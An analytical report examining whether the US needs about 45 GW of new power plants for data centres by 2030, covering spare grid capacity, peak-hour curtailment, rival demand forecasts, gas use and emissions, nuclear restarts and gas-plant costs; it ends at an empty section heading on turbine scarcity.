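Levitt and Giuffre, using data up to mid-2025, estimate that the US has about 70 GW of spare capacity even when supply is tightest. They expect the surplus to stay near that level for the next few years, not counting demand from new data centres. On paper, this is almost twice the 37 GW that Moody's demand forecast seems to require, so the US would need no new plants for data centres.

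But much of the surplus is in the wrong place. Developers want to build a disproportionate share of their data centres on the most constrained grids, especially the one run by PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia. PJM's surplus has shrunk sharply. In Texas, new factories and other industrial customers could use up capacity that developers hope to get for data centres. Even within one region, the lines and transformers around a very large site may be too small to bring in power from plants with spare capacity.

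EPRI also reports that spare capacity has become scarce in several regions. It cites a 2024 assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. According to that assessment, roughly half of the continent's jurisdictions could have too little reserve capacity by 2029.

Utilities have responded by keeping old plants open. Since the start of 2023, owners have delayed or cancelled the retirement of more than 37 GW of coal capacity, a third of what they had planned to close. Some of these plants will switch to gas. Levitt and Giuffre's outlook already accounts for expected retirements and for new plants that developers plan to build, so it would be wrong to add this 37 GW to the 70 GW surplus. Some of the surplus may therefore be the same new plants that Moody's counts.

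Keeping a coal plant open until the early 2030s also lowers the total, because the estimate stops in 2030. The owner will still have to replace the plant eventually, but that cost will come later.

If data centres could use just a quarter of the 70 GW of spare capacity, the need for dependable capacity would fall from 37 GW to about 20 GW. Spare capacity could therefore change this estimate more than any load factor in the usual planning range. How much of it data centres can use depends on where developers build and what the local grid can carry.

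### If data centres cut their use in the tightest hours

A grid built for its highest peak has spare capacity in almost every other hour. A new customer that cuts its power use during those peaks can use that capacity without requiring another plant. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much new demand the existing US system could take if new customers did this.

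They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in their areas. These 22 serve 95% of peak demand in the continental United States. For each one, the researchers took the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand in the nine years as the most its system could serve in that season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and cut it back whenever the total went over the limit. The share of its electricity that the new load gives up in a year is:

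curtailment rate = sum over all hours of max(0, L + N − T) ÷ (8,760 × N)

L is existing demand in a given hour, N is the new load and T is the seasonal limit. Suppose a system has a limit of 100 GW and gains 10 GW of data centres. When other customers use 85 GW, the data centres run normally. When other customers use 93 GW, the total would be 103 GW, so the data centres have to cut 3 GW, or 30% of their use. The researchers chose an average yearly curtailment rate, then found the largest N that kept curtailment at that level.

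| Curtailment rate | New load the US system could take | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average length of each cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A curtailment rate of 0.25% is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. In practice the data centres would spread the cuts over 85 hours, reducing their use by about a quarter on average. They would keep at least half of their power in 88% of those hours.

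Even the lowest row is more than twice the 32 GW of maximum use in the worked example. Taken at face value, the study implies that the existing system could serve all of the growth Moody's expects if data centres went without 0.25% of their electricity. The researchers caution that their results don't mean the country can do without new plants for peak demand or a larger grid.

The model's biggest omission is transmission. It treats each balancing authority as if power could flow freely within it, but a gigawatt site might overload the local lines even when the region has plenty of power. Spare generating capacity also varies by region. At a curtailment rate of 0.5%, PJM could take 18 GW, MISO (the grid operator for much of the Midwest) 15 GW and Texas 10 GW, while several western authorities could take only 1 or 2 GW each. Unlike Levitt and Giuffre's estimate, this one shows the most room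 in PJM, because PJM is so large and because data centres there would cut their use at the peaks.

The study also leaves out how quickly plants can start and change their output. It uses the summer limit for spring and autumn, when owners take many plants out of service for maintenance. Some of the plants that helped a power system meet a record peak in 2018 may have since closed. Homes and factories will also use some of the spare capacity as their demand grows.

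Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The researchers didn't count the reserves that grid operators hold above the highest demand they have seen. They also assumed that data centres run at full power in every hour, whereas a real site would sometimes already be using less when grid operators asked it to cut back. Because the errors go in both directions, the exact gigawatt figures aren't very reliable. The basic result is more reliable because it follows from how demand varies. The authorities' average demand was only 53% of their peak, and the highest peaks were short.

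### Whether data centres will agree to cut their use

Levitt and Giuffre doubt that electricity prices alone will persuade operators to cut back, because doing so is complex and an interruption is enormously costly. But planned cuts of a few hours may cost less than that suggests. If an AI data centre cost US$50,000 per kilowatt and its owner writes off the full amount over five years, each idle kilowatt costs about US$1.14 an hour, or US$25 a year if it is idle for 22 hours.

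At Moody's average price, building enough power plant capacity to supply the same kilowatt, plus a 15% reserve, costs about US$2,800. Assuming repayment and profit come to 10% a year, that is US$280 a year, 11 times the cost of the idle machines. Lost sales could cost the data centre more than the idle machines do, but the plant would be cheaper only if they cost far more.

The data centre bears the cost of the interruption, but most of the saving goes to someone else. Many operators also promise their customers uninterrupted service. In return for accepting interruptions, utilities can offer data centres a quicker grid connection, which is valuable to a developer facing a wait of several years.

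A utility can avoid building a plant only if it is sure the data centre will cut its power use when needed. The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke centre that published the curtailment study, therefore defines flexibility as a binding, enforceable commitment to reduce use when the utility or grid operator orders it. In March 2026 it announced guidance to help states write such commitments into their rules, while federal regulators were considering their own rules for connecting large customers.

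How a data centre cuts its use of grid power during shortages also affects the number of plants needed. It can delay non-urgent work, move work to another site, or run on batteries or its existing backup generators. None of these requires a new power plant, although pollution limits restrict how long diesel generators can run. If the data centre builds its own gas plant to use during shortages, the new capacity is on its site instead of on the grid, and Moody's counts both. Levitt and Giuffre expect stricter rules on availability to favour gas over short-lasting batteries, which would reduce the saving in new capacity.

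Companies are now testing these options. Google already reduces non-urgent computing when some grids are under stress, Norris and colleagues report, and Microsoft has for years used backup generators under an agreement that helped a utility, Black Hills Energy, avoid major investment in new generation. *Powering Data Centers* (Wilson, 2026) lists nine trials under way or completed in EPRI's flexibility programme, which has more than 60 participating companies. In Phoenix and Chicago, operators adjust AI work to the needs of the grid. Another trial moves computing between Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. In London, AI data centres respond to requests made a day ahead, an hour ahead or in real time. A site under construction in Manassas, Virginia, will be flexible from the start.

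These trials can show that the technology works, but they provide much less evidence that operators of very large sites would accept dozens of interruptions every year under a contract with penalties.

Connection rules are at a similarly early stage. Since 2022, an interim process in Texas has let grid planners study large customers as flexible, and the California utility PG&E has a programme that gives some customers faster access if they can cut their power use when the grid is constrained. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published in November, reviewed policies in 17 markets, including "non-firm" connections, which let the grid operator restrict a customer's supply at certain times. It found that these connections can get data centres onto the grid sooner, but that most policies for faster connections are too new for anyone to measure their effect.

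Forecasters often leave out flexibility. EPRI, for example, did so when it modelled which plants would supply data centres in 2030, so its results may include plants that flexible data centres wouldn't need. A modest assumption seems best for Moody's estimate. If data centres could reliably cut a third of the 32 GW when supply is tightest, the need for dependable capacity would fall by about 12 GW, including the reserve. No published work yet shows that utilities can count on that much by 2030, but it is far less than the Duke study's theoretical maximum.

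### Bank of America's gap of more than 100 GW

In July 2026, Bank of America analysts projected that data-centre demand would exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). They expect data centres to rely more on on-site gas plants and batteries as a result.

Moody's estimate of 45 GW is the total capacity of the new plants that data centres need, whoever builds them. Bank of America's estimate is the capacity that would still be missing after utilities build what they have planned. If the two agreed about demand, Bank of America's figure would be smaller, since some of the utilities' new plants would serve data centres. But it is more than twice as large as Moody's, so the difference in definitions can't explain the disagreement.

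If data centres drew an extra 100 GW at their busiest and averaged 75% of that over the year, they would use an extra 657 TWh a year, more than the 426 TWh the IEA projects for all US data centres in 2030. Even if the 100 GW were rated capacity, of which data centres used only 48% on average, they would use about 420 TWh more a year, twice the growth in Moody's forecast.

Other forecasters also expect growth on the scale Bank of America does. S&P Global (2026) reported that its 451 Research group expects data centres' demand for grid power to rise by 119 GW, from 64 GW in 2025 to 183 GW in 2030. Less than a year earlier, the group had expected 117 GW in 2030. Its forecast of 728 TWh may predate the upward revision, because it fits the older figure much better, with a load factor of 71% instead of 45%. US utilities expect peak demand from all customers to grow by 166 GW in five years, according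 to a survey of their forecasts by the consultancy Grid Strategies (*National Load Growth Report 2025*, 2025). Data centres account for about 55% of that growth, or 91 GW.

Forecasts based on developers' plans tend to be too high, for the same reasons that the Texas queue overstates demand. BloombergNEF found that Ohio Power's list of requests shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW when the utility required financial commitments from large customers. If the 91 GW shrank in the same proportion, about 39 GW would remain, not far from the 32 GW of maximum use in the worked example. But utilities usually discount requests before including them in a forecast, so the true reduction should be smaller.

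A different forecast gives more reason to think that Moody's 45 GW is too low. Smith and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory start from equipment shipments, as the IEA does, but they expect US data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. If 40 TWh of that growth came in 2025, as the IEA's estimates suggest, the remaining 417 TWh would require about 73 GW of dependable capacity, twice as much as the worked example. The researchers didn't model grid shortages or other changes that might slow the industry, so their forecast is closer to what data centres would use if they could get the power. Even so, a shortfall of more than 100 GW on top of everything utilities plan to build looks too high.

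## Why most of the new plants would burn gas, and how much

More than 30 GW of the 45 GW in Moody's estimate would burn natural gas. According to The Straits Times, utilities want gas plants because they can turn them up when customers need power. Solar and wind farms depend on the weather, which matters for data centres because they use almost as much electricity at night as at noon. A 2025 change in tax credits has also made solar and wind less attractive.

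### Supplying 1 GW day and night

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 1 GW. A 1 GW gas plant can supply it except during breakdowns and maintenance. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% would need four times the capacity to produce the same electricity over a year. If the farm produced nearly all its electricity in ten hours a day, batteries would have to supply about 14 gigawatt-hours over the other 14 hours. That would take 3.5 GW of four-hour batteries, not counting losses. Even then, the data centre would run short during a cloudy week in December.

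Large solar farms typically need about 2.5 hectares per megawatt, so 4 GW of panels would cover about 10,000 hectares. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) describes two gas plants in west Texas, for Amazon and Microsoft, that could generate more than 10 GW on sites totalling about 4,000 hectares. BloombergNEF says data-centre developers have made little use of renewables in their own power plants because of land and controllability.

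Few data centres would try to run on solar alone. On a shared grid, another gigawatt of solar saves a lot of gas but replaces few gas plants, because its capacity credit is low.

Wind farms can produce electricity at night, but not on demand, and the best sites are often far from the data centres. Bloomberg's account of Moody's mix doesn't mention wind. Wind's share of planned US generating capacity fell from 21.4% in 2022 to 10.3% in 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Data Center Power Surge*.

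Nuclear reactors run day and night and need little land, and fuel is a small part of their cost. A new large reactor takes about a decade to build, so the realistic ways to add nuclear power by 2030 are restarting closed reactors and upgrading running ones.

Solar and batteries are also quicker to build than gas plants. Developers can build a large solar farm in one or two years once they have permits and a grid connection, while buyers of the most efficient gas turbines wait several years for delivery.

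### The tax credits that changed in July 2025

On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended federal tax credits for new solar and wind farms years early. The investment credit usually covered 30% of a project's cost, so losing it raises the net cost of a US$100 million project by 43%, from US$70 million to US$100 million.

A solar or wind farm still qualifies if construction began by 4 July 2026, or if it is in service by the end of 2027. Developers who started in time generally have about four years to finish, so many of the solar farms that open before 2031 will still get the credit. Batteries and nuclear plants can qualify into the 2030s, although the law restricts their use of Chinese components. The change should affect solar farms planned for the 2030s more than those in Moody's estimate. It also gives developers a reason to choose batteries over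 more panels.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, reports that planned non-renewable capacity grew by 71% between January 2025 and January 2026, while planned renewable capacity grew by 2%. It attributes the shift to the loss of the credits and demand from AI. These happened at the same time, so the totals can't show how much each contributed. Solar was still the largest source in developers' plans in 2026, with 45.6% of planned capacity compared with 18.1% for gas.

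Moody's expects a much larger gas share because it counts only the plants that data centres need. Developers would build many of those solar farms anyway, to serve other customers or replace old plants. Deciding which plants on a shared grid are "for" data centres is partly an accounting choice, and an analyst who assigned more of the planned solar to data centres would get a smaller gas share.

### The case for gas

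The American Action Forum's argument is mainly about grid connections. In PJM's territory, connecting a gas plant cost an average of US$24 per kilowatt between 2017 and 2022, compared with US$253 for solar and US$335 for offshore wind. Gas plants often stand near existing lines, while solar and wind farms may need new substations and long connections. Developers also finished 32% of the gas projects proposed between 2000 and 2018, compared with 14% of the solar projects.

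The difference in connection costs is US$229 per kilowatt, less than a tenth of the average building cost in Moody's estimate, although a solar farm also produces less electricity per kilowatt. The completion rates are old, and even the higher one, for gas, means that two-thirds of projects failed.

Godsil (2026), writing for Energy In Depth, an advocacy project of US oil and gas producers, goes further and calls gas the "only viable and rapidly deployable power source" for AI. Gas is viable, but the wait for turbines makes it hard to call "rapidly deployable", and "only" is wrong because developers plan more than twice as much solar as gas.

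A more neutral forecast, *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), also finds that gas provides most of the additional supply for data centres under the policies in its reference scenario. Developers already have more than enough projects planned to reach Moody's 30 GW. Rives and Dlin (2026) counted about five times that much US fossil-fuel capacity in planning or early construction, 156.9 GW, of which about 98% is gas.

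The planned total had grown by at least 10% every quarter since May 2024, but it grew by just 1% in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts told Rives and Dlin that developers might be focusing on projects they had already announced, or worrying about demand after 2030.

### The case for more solar and batteries

The Environmental Integrity Project, a US environmental group, wants data centres to run on solar and wind with ample batteries. In its report *The Power Behind AI*, Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues (2026) argue that a new technology shouldn't depend on fossil fuels. Where developers build gas plants, the group wants regulators to require efficient ones, such as combined-cycle plants.

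Fuel prices are a commercial reason for the same policy. Tony Lenoir, an analyst at 451 Research, said AI data centres need solar and wind because these sources protect buyers from volatile fuel markets (S&P Global, 2026). He said this after the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the third major shock to world energy markets in six years.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had contracted nearly 135 GW of clean power by February 2026, about five times as much as in 2022. Solar makes up 55–60% of corporate clean-energy contracts. These contracts help developers finance solar farms. They don't usually require the electricity to reach the data centre at the hour it is needed, so a company can buy as much solar electricity as it uses in a year and still depend on gas at night.

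Batteries address part of that problem. In March 2026 Michigan's regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts to help supply an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global. Batteries can also smooth the sudden swings in power use when thousands of chips train a model together, and let an on-site gas plant run more steadily.

Adding 10 GW of solar to Moody's mix, at a capacity factor of 25%, would produce about 22 TWh a year and cut the gas use Moody's expects by nearly a tenth. Batteries could replace some of the gas plants that would run only a few hours at peak times. Neither would remove the need for most of the 30 GW if data centre operators insist on full power through a long winter cold spell.

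The companies' own choices could also change the mix. Wilson and colleagues find that commitments to carbon-free energy shift investment towards low-emission plants and storage. Ben Levitt of S&P told Rives and Dlin that longer planning horizons favour clean energy, because operators have time to consider options such as advanced nuclear or geothermal power. A large gas share is therefore a reasonable forecast for plants that must open by 2030, but a poor guide to the decade after that.

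### Which nuclear reactors are restarting

Three closed US reactors, with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW, have serious restart projects. McDermott (2026) reported in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* that no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. The US Department of Energy is lending the three projects up to US$4.4 billion.

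| Reactor | Capacity | Owner | Technology company buying power | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | Holtec | – | By March 2027 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Constellation | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | About 610 MW | NextEra | Google | Early 2029 |

Palisades is the furthest along. Holtec began loading fuel in August 2026 but stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Engineers built a machine to retrieve it within two weeks. In October, Carmody and Smith (2026) reported in *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* that US energy secretary Chris Wright thought the reactor might restart by the end of November.

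The Palisades nuclear plant had not restarted by 30 November. All 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor had reached cold shutdown, meaning its cooling water was below 93°C and at atmospheric pressure, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the control and safety systems, bring the cooling water to operating temperature and pressure, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise its output in stages. Its contracts to sell the power require the plant to be in service by March 2027, which leaves little time for another problem like the one in September.

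Crane is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, where another reactor partly melted down in 1979. Constellation is spending US$1.6 billion on the restart and has a 20-year agreement with Microsoft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation had also asked for an exemption and three licence changes, and said the project was ahead of schedule. Duane Arnold's restart is further off. The plant closed in August 2020, two months before its planned retirement, after a storm damaged it.

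Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, told McDermott that the owners aren't spending enough to make these old plants safe in more extreme weather. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, called the work complicated but relatively straightforward. Both views will get their first real test at Palisades.

The three reactors' combined capacity is exactly 5% of 45 GW, while Moody's puts restarts at less than 5%. It may have used slightly lower capacities or left out Palisades, the only one without a technology company as a buyer. Without Palisades, the share would be 3.2%. At a capacity factor of 90%, all three would produce about 18 TWh a year, roughly 9% of the growth the IEA expects in data centres' electricity use.

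Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, so more nuclear power before 2030 would have to come mainly from upgrades. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* describes a US$4.3 billion deal to add 890 MW by improving equipment at existing plants. That is more than any single restart would add, but upgrades don't appear in Bloomberg's summary of Moody's mix.

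### Checking the 4 billion cubic feet

Bloomberg reported 4 billion cubic feet of additional gas without giving a period, but the figure must be daily. A modern combined-cycle plant burns about 6.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas to make one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. A cubic foot of gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so 4 billion cubic feet would produce roughly 640,000 MWh. At full output, 30 GW of plants would generate that much in 21 hours. If the volume were annual, the plants would run for less than one day a year, too little to justify spending billions of dollars on them.

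An earlier Moody's report estimated that AI would add 2–4 billion cubic feet a day to US gas demand over four or five years, according to the American Oil & Gas Reporter's *Data centers LNG exports to boost 2025 natural gas prices*.

The daily figure raises a different problem. Over a year, 4 billion cubic feet a day would produce about 230 TWh in combined-cycle plants:

4 billion × 1,037 Btu × 365 ÷ 6.5 million Btu per MWh ≈ 233 million MWh

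That is more than the 202 TWh of growth the IEA forecasts in data-centre electricity use, so it leaves nothing for the solar farms and reactors to supply. The gas plants would have to run at a capacity factor of 89%. At a more typical 60%, they would produce 158 TWh and burn 2.7 billion cubic feet of gas a day.

Less efficient plants could explain much of the difference. Simple-cycle plants waste the turbine's exhaust heat, but they are easier to get than combined-cycle plants during the turbine shortage. Day and Chediak's emissions estimate implies a heat rate of about 9.1 million Btu per MWh for a typical simple-cycle plant. The table shows how much gas 30 GW of plants would burn under different assumptions.

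| Plants and use | Gas burned per day |
|---|---|
| All combined-cycle, 60% capacity factor | 2.7 billion cubic feet |
| Half combined-cycle and half simple-cycle, 60% | 3.2 billion cubic feet |
| All simple-cycle, 60% | 3.8 billion cubic feet |
| All combined-cycle, 89% | 4.0 billion cubic feet |
| All combined-cycle, full output for a whole day | 4.5 billion cubic feet |

Moody's might also have meant a day of high demand rather than an average one. Pipeline companies have to plan for the coldest days, when power plants and household heating compete for gas, and 4 billion cubic feet would be a sensible figure for such a day. Rounding alone can't explain the gap, since even 3.5 billion cubic feet a day would produce about 200 TWh a year in combined-cycle plants.

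Another possibility is that the new plants would run near full capacity while older, less efficient ones ran less. The new plants could then burn 4 billion cubic feet a day, but national gas use would rise by less than that. We can't tell which explanation is right without Moody's calculation. About 3 billion cubic feet a day seems a better estimate of average use, and 4 billion is reasonable for days of high demand or a less efficient fleet.

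S&P Global's older estimate implies a similar amount of gas per gigawatt. Data Center Dynamics' *Data center growth to precipitate natural gas demand in US* reported that S&P expected demand of up to 3 billion cubic feet a day if gas provided half of up to 50 GW of new supply. At that rate, 30 GW of gas plants would burn 3.6 billion cubic feet a day. With a larger gas share, S&P's estimate rose to as much as 6 billion by 2030. The pipeline industry's trade association estimated that 3–10 billion cubic feet a day of new pipeline capacity would be needed by 2030, Nemec reported in Pipeline & Gas Journal. Pipeline companies benefit from a high estimate, but they also have to build enough capacity for peak days.

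Data centres could increase gas use without any new plants. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models a case in which their demand grows faster than in its baseline. In that case, developers couldn't add much more capacity by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants would run harder and supply 55–85% of the extra electricity. If the IEA's demand forecast is too low, gas use could therefore exceed Moody's figure even if developers build no more than 30 GW.

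### Gas supply and prices

US gas production is large enough to make an additional 4 billion cubic feet a day manageable. In the November edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, expects production to average 113 billion cubic feet a day in 2026. The addition Moody's estimates is 3.5% of that. Producers are adding more than 5 billion cubic feet a day in 2026, and the EIA expects them to add another 4.6 billion in 2027.

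Exporters, who cool gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG) and ship it overseas, are competing for the same supply. The EIA expects LNG exports to rise from 15.1 billion cubic feet a day in 2025 to 19 billion in 2027, an increase almost as large as Moody's entire estimate for data centres. New power plants and export terminals together could strain supply much more than either would alone.

Forecasts of the price at Henry Hub, the main US benchmark, changed considerably during 2026. The January forecast is from EIA's *We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* (2026), and the February forecast is from that month's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Prices are in US dollars per million Btu.

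| Forecast made in | Average for 2026 | Average for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Just under $3.50 | Just under $4.60 |
| February 2026 | About $4.30 | Almost $4.40 |
| November 2026 | $3.37 | $2.88 |

The February forecast followed Winter Storm Fern, which drained gas from storage. By November, strong production and a warm start to winter had brought the forecasts down. The change in the 2027 forecast since January would lower a combined-cycle plant's fuel cost from about US$30 to US$19 per MWh. An owner who must buy gas for 30 years faces a serious risk from a price that moves this much in ten months.

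The conflict between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, affected gas prices abroad very differently. Attacks on tankers and other disruption cut LNG exports through the Strait of Hormuz. The European benchmark rose from an average of US$11.27 in February to US$28.51 in October, and the East Asian benchmark rose from US$10.82 to US$28.59. At October's European price, fuel for a combined-cycle plant would cost about US$185 per MWh.

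US power plants avoided that shock largely because exporters can ship only as much gas as their terminals can liquefy, so high prices overseas can't increase exports much until companies build more terminals. Each new terminal weakens this protection. The EIA's forecasts stop in 2027, before many of Moody's plants would open, so the low price for that year is a poor guide to what those plants will pay for gas in 2030.

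Demand is expected to keep growing after 2030. Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer* reports that the data centres' gas use is projected to grow by 15 billion cubic feet a day by 2035. That is nearly four times Moody's volume, and producers would find it much harder to meet without higher prices.

### How much carbon dioxide 30 GW would emit

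If all 30 GW were combined-cycle plants running at a capacity factor of 60%, they would emit about 54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year:

1. 30 GW × 8.76 × 0.6 = 158 TWh a year, or 158 million MWh.
2. Burning a million Btu of gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At 6.5 million Btu per MWh, that makes 0.345 tonnes per MWh.
3. 158 million MWh × 0.345 tonnes = 54 million tonnes.

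The whole US power sector emitted about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, so these plants would add 3.7%. Simple-cycle plants producing the same electricity would emit 76 million tonnes, or 5.1%. Burning Moody's full 4 billion cubic feet of gas every day would emit about 80 million tonnes a year.

Published totals for data-centre gas plants are much higher, mainly because they include every project developers have proposed. Day and Chediak estimate that 126 GW of proposed on-site plants would emit 318 million tonnes a year at a capacity factor of 60%, though they expect developers won't build them all. Scaled to 30 GW, their estimate is 76 million tonnes, the same as the simple-cycle figure above.

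Bird and colleagues reach an even larger total of 662 million US tons of greenhouse gases, about 600 million tonnes, for 143 GW. They assume that the plants run at the maximum their permits allow. If all 143 GW ran every hour of the year, that total would equal 0.48 tonnes per MWh, almost exactly the rate in Day and Chediak's estimate. The difference between the two totals therefore comes mostly from how many plants there will be and how much they will run.

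These figures exclude leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from wells and pipelines. They also exclude emissions from coal plants that stay open because of data centres. A coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, so if delayed closures added 50 TWh of coal power a year, the extra emissions would nearly equal those of all 30 GW of combined-cycle gas plants.

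## What the plants cost and whether they can be ready by 2030

Moody's estimate averages about US$2,440 per kilowatt. Solar farms, batteries and restarted reactors mostly cost less, so the gas plants must cost more, roughly US$2,800–2,900 per kilowatt. Developers building gas plants today pay much less, but those planning one for the end of the decade are quoted prices closer to Moody's, because turbine orders have jumped and only a few companies make large turbines. The turbine shortage also limits how many plants can open by 2030.

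### What the average implies for gas plants

Outside figures can substitute for Moody's unpublished costs for everything except gas. The table's solar and battery costs are midpoints from Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), the July edition of the investment bank's yearly survey of US power costs. For nuclear restarts, the table uses Constellation's budget for the Crane reactor, US$1.6 billion for 835 MW. The split between solar and batteries is the illustrative one used in the capacity calculation.

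| Plants | Capacity | Cost per kilowatt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 8 GW | US$1,550 | US$12.4 billion |
| Four-hour batteries | 5 GW | US$1,270 | US$6.4 billion |
| Nuclear restarts | 2 GW | US$1,920 | US$3.8 billion |
| Gas (the remainder) | 30 GW | US$2,910 | US$87.4 billion |
| All plants | 45 GW | US$2,440 | US$110 billion |

Lazard prices batteries by the energy they store, at US$270–365 per kilowatt-hour. A four-hour battery stores four kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt of output, so it costs US$1,080–1,460 per kilowatt.

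Other reasonable assumptions don't change the gas figure much. It would be about US$2,800 per kilowatt with Lazard's highest costs for solar and batteries, and about US$3,030 with the lowest. Doubling the cost of the restarts would lower it by US$130. Moody's expects "more than" 30 GW of gas. If that means 32 GW, with correspondingly less solar and storage, the figure would be about US$2,820.

### How that compares with current prices

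Lazard estimates that a new combined-cycle plant costs US$1,450–2,100 per kilowatt and a simple-cycle plant US$1,100–1,650. The US$2,910 cost in the table is nearly 40% above the top of the combined-cycle range.

Those ranges describe plants that developers are building today. For combined-cycle plants in early development that would open after 2028, Lazard found quotes of US$2,400–2,600. These quotes are the better comparison, since many of the plants in Moody's estimate would open in 2029 or 2030. Lazard expects its main range to rise as these projects reach construction, and prices to ease somewhat after that.

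Moody's implied cost is still US$300–500 above the quotes. Interest during construction could explain part of the difference. If a builder spends the money evenly over the 24 months that Lazard allows for a gas plant, each dollar is tied up for a year on average. At Lazard's 7.7% cost of capital, that adds about US$190 to a plant priced at US$2,500. The costs specific to plants on data-centre sites may explain some of the rest. The remainder is small compared with the uncertainty in the mix of plants.

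Moody's gas volume is harder to reconcile with its building cost. The 4 billion cubic feet a day would make more sense if many of the plants were simple-cycle, which use more fuel for the same output, but those plants are cheap to build. If half of the 30 GW cost US$1,375 per kilowatt, the middle of Lazard's simple-cycle range, and the other half cost US$2,500, all 45 GW would cost about US$81 billion, well below Moody's US$110 billion. On-site plants made up of many small generators could be both inefficient and expensive, or Moody's may have applied a high combined-cycle price to every gas plant.

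Utilities' filings with state regulators are another source of prices. In the July edition of its cost forecasts, E3 (2026) concluded that adding up materials, labour and equipment no longer gives a realistic price for gas plants due between 2026 and 2030. The consultancy now starts from a database of planned plants that the data company Halcyon compiles from regulators' dockets, environmental filings and federal statistics. E3 sees no sign of capital costs falling this decade. Its forecasts leave out transmission and interest during construction, so they should be lower than an estimate that includes either.

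The price in a filing may also leave out the gas pipeline. In *Why the true cost of new gas plants is much higher*, Craighill (2026) of GridLab, a California research organisation, argues that regulators tend to overlook the cost of piping, buying and storing gas, which can raise the total by around 30%. Gas Outlook (2026) reports the same percentage from GridLab's research on a single proposed plant in Wisconsin, so 30% may not be typical. A plant next to a large pipeline with spare capacity needs much less new equipment.

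If the 30% applied to all of Moody's gas plants, it would add about US$26 billion. Electricity customers would pay much of that through the price of delivered gas, because pipeline owners recover their costs from the companies that ship gas. Adding the pipelines to the building cost without reducing the fuel bill would therefore count much of that cost twice.

### How fast the price of a gas plant has risen

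The clearest evidence comes from Lazard's yearly estimates of levelised cost, the average price per MWh that a plant would need over its life to pay for construction, fuel, upkeep and the investors' return. For a new combined-cycle plant, Lazard's range was US$48–109 in 2025, and the cost had risen by 3% since 2024, according to pv magazine's *Despite low gas prices, solar, wind remain cheapest sources of power* (2025). In 2026 the range is US$51–129. The middle of the range therefore rose from about US$76 in 2024 to US$79 in 2025 and US$90 in 2026, with most of the increase between 2025 and 2026.

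The increase comes mainly from the cost of building the plant. Fuel prices don't explain it, because Lazard uses a standard gas price of US$3.45 per million Btu to make its estimates comparable from year to year. Lazard's 2025 Business Wire release said the cost of gas-fired power was at a 10-year high, and a year later it was at a 15-year high.

The range is wide mostly because some plants run much more than others. Lazard's cheapest case has a capacity factor of 90% and its most expensive one 30%. Construction accounts for US$25 of the US$51 per MWh in the cheapest case and US$92 of the US$129 in the most expensive, because the owner of the latter has to recover a larger building cost from a third of the output.

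Quotes for future plants show a steeper rise than the levelised costs. The midpoint of Lazard's range for today's projects is US$1,775 per kilowatt, and the midpoint of the quotes for plants after 2028 is US$2,500, or 41% more. That would raise the cost of an 800 MW plant from US$1.4 billion to US$2 billion.

According to E3, plants already in development have absorbed higher prices for materials and labour, including the cost of finding workers, while plants still in planning face the same increases and also have to buy turbines at current prices. The gas plants in Moody's estimate include both groups, and their total cost depends on how many owners secured turbines early.

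Gas has become more expensive, and Lazard reports higher costs for solar, wind and storage too, partly because of import tariffs. The tariffs on lithium-ion batteries reduced US buyers' access to cheap Chinese cells and reversed the previous year's fall in storage costs. The Supreme Court struck down one group of tariffs in February 2026, which led E3 to lower its assumptions, but several other tariffs still apply.

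E3 expects gas plants to become cheaper in the 2030s, once turbine makers have expanded and the first wave of data-centre demand has passed. In its middle scenario, costs return to their pre-2025 level only in the late 2030s. A utility that pays US$2,800 per kilowatt in 2029 may still be charging customers for that plant when other utilities can build the same kind for far less.

### Why turbines are scarce

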